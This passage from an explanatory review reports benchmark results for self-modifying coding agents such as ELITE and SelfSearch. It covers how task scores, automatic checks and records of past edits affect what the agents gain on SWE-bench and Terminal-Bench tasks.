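The machines that used task scores improved greatly on the tasks they had practised but barely on others. A variant of ELITE fits this pattern, though it was run only once. Ren and colleagues tested the seven children on thirty of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 91.7% but lowered the Polyglot score to 62.0%.

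ELITE still has to run its programs. Without the automatic checks, its SWE-bench Pro score was 59.4%, slightly below the initial agent's. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven children behind the first accepted update in one run. Six solved more than three quarters of the tasks, but the seventh solved only 3.3%. The language model's knowledge of programming seems to act as a prior. The model can often predict from the code that a change will help, so a task score adds less information, but it can't reliably predict whether the code will work.

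In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), each agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including failed edits, and uses them to decide what to change next. For example, one agent saw only a clipped version of a record, so it wrote a text-search tool, which a later version of the agent used to find related code in a real software project. Two lines of agents developed side by side for ten generations and shared their records.

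With DeepSeek models, the search cost $4.03. It raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 65.2% to 73.0% for one final agent and 71.9% for the other. Two searches guided by scores on ten development tasks cost about twice as much and did no better on the 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Yang and colleagues kept for comparison. Without the records, average success on the full set of 120 tasks fell from 86.7% to 83.8%, a difference of three or four tasks.

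On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers eight programming languages, one of the two final agents rose from the initial 68.3% to 73.3%, while the other fell to 66.7%. The search had not indicated which was better, and Yang and colleagues found out by testing them.
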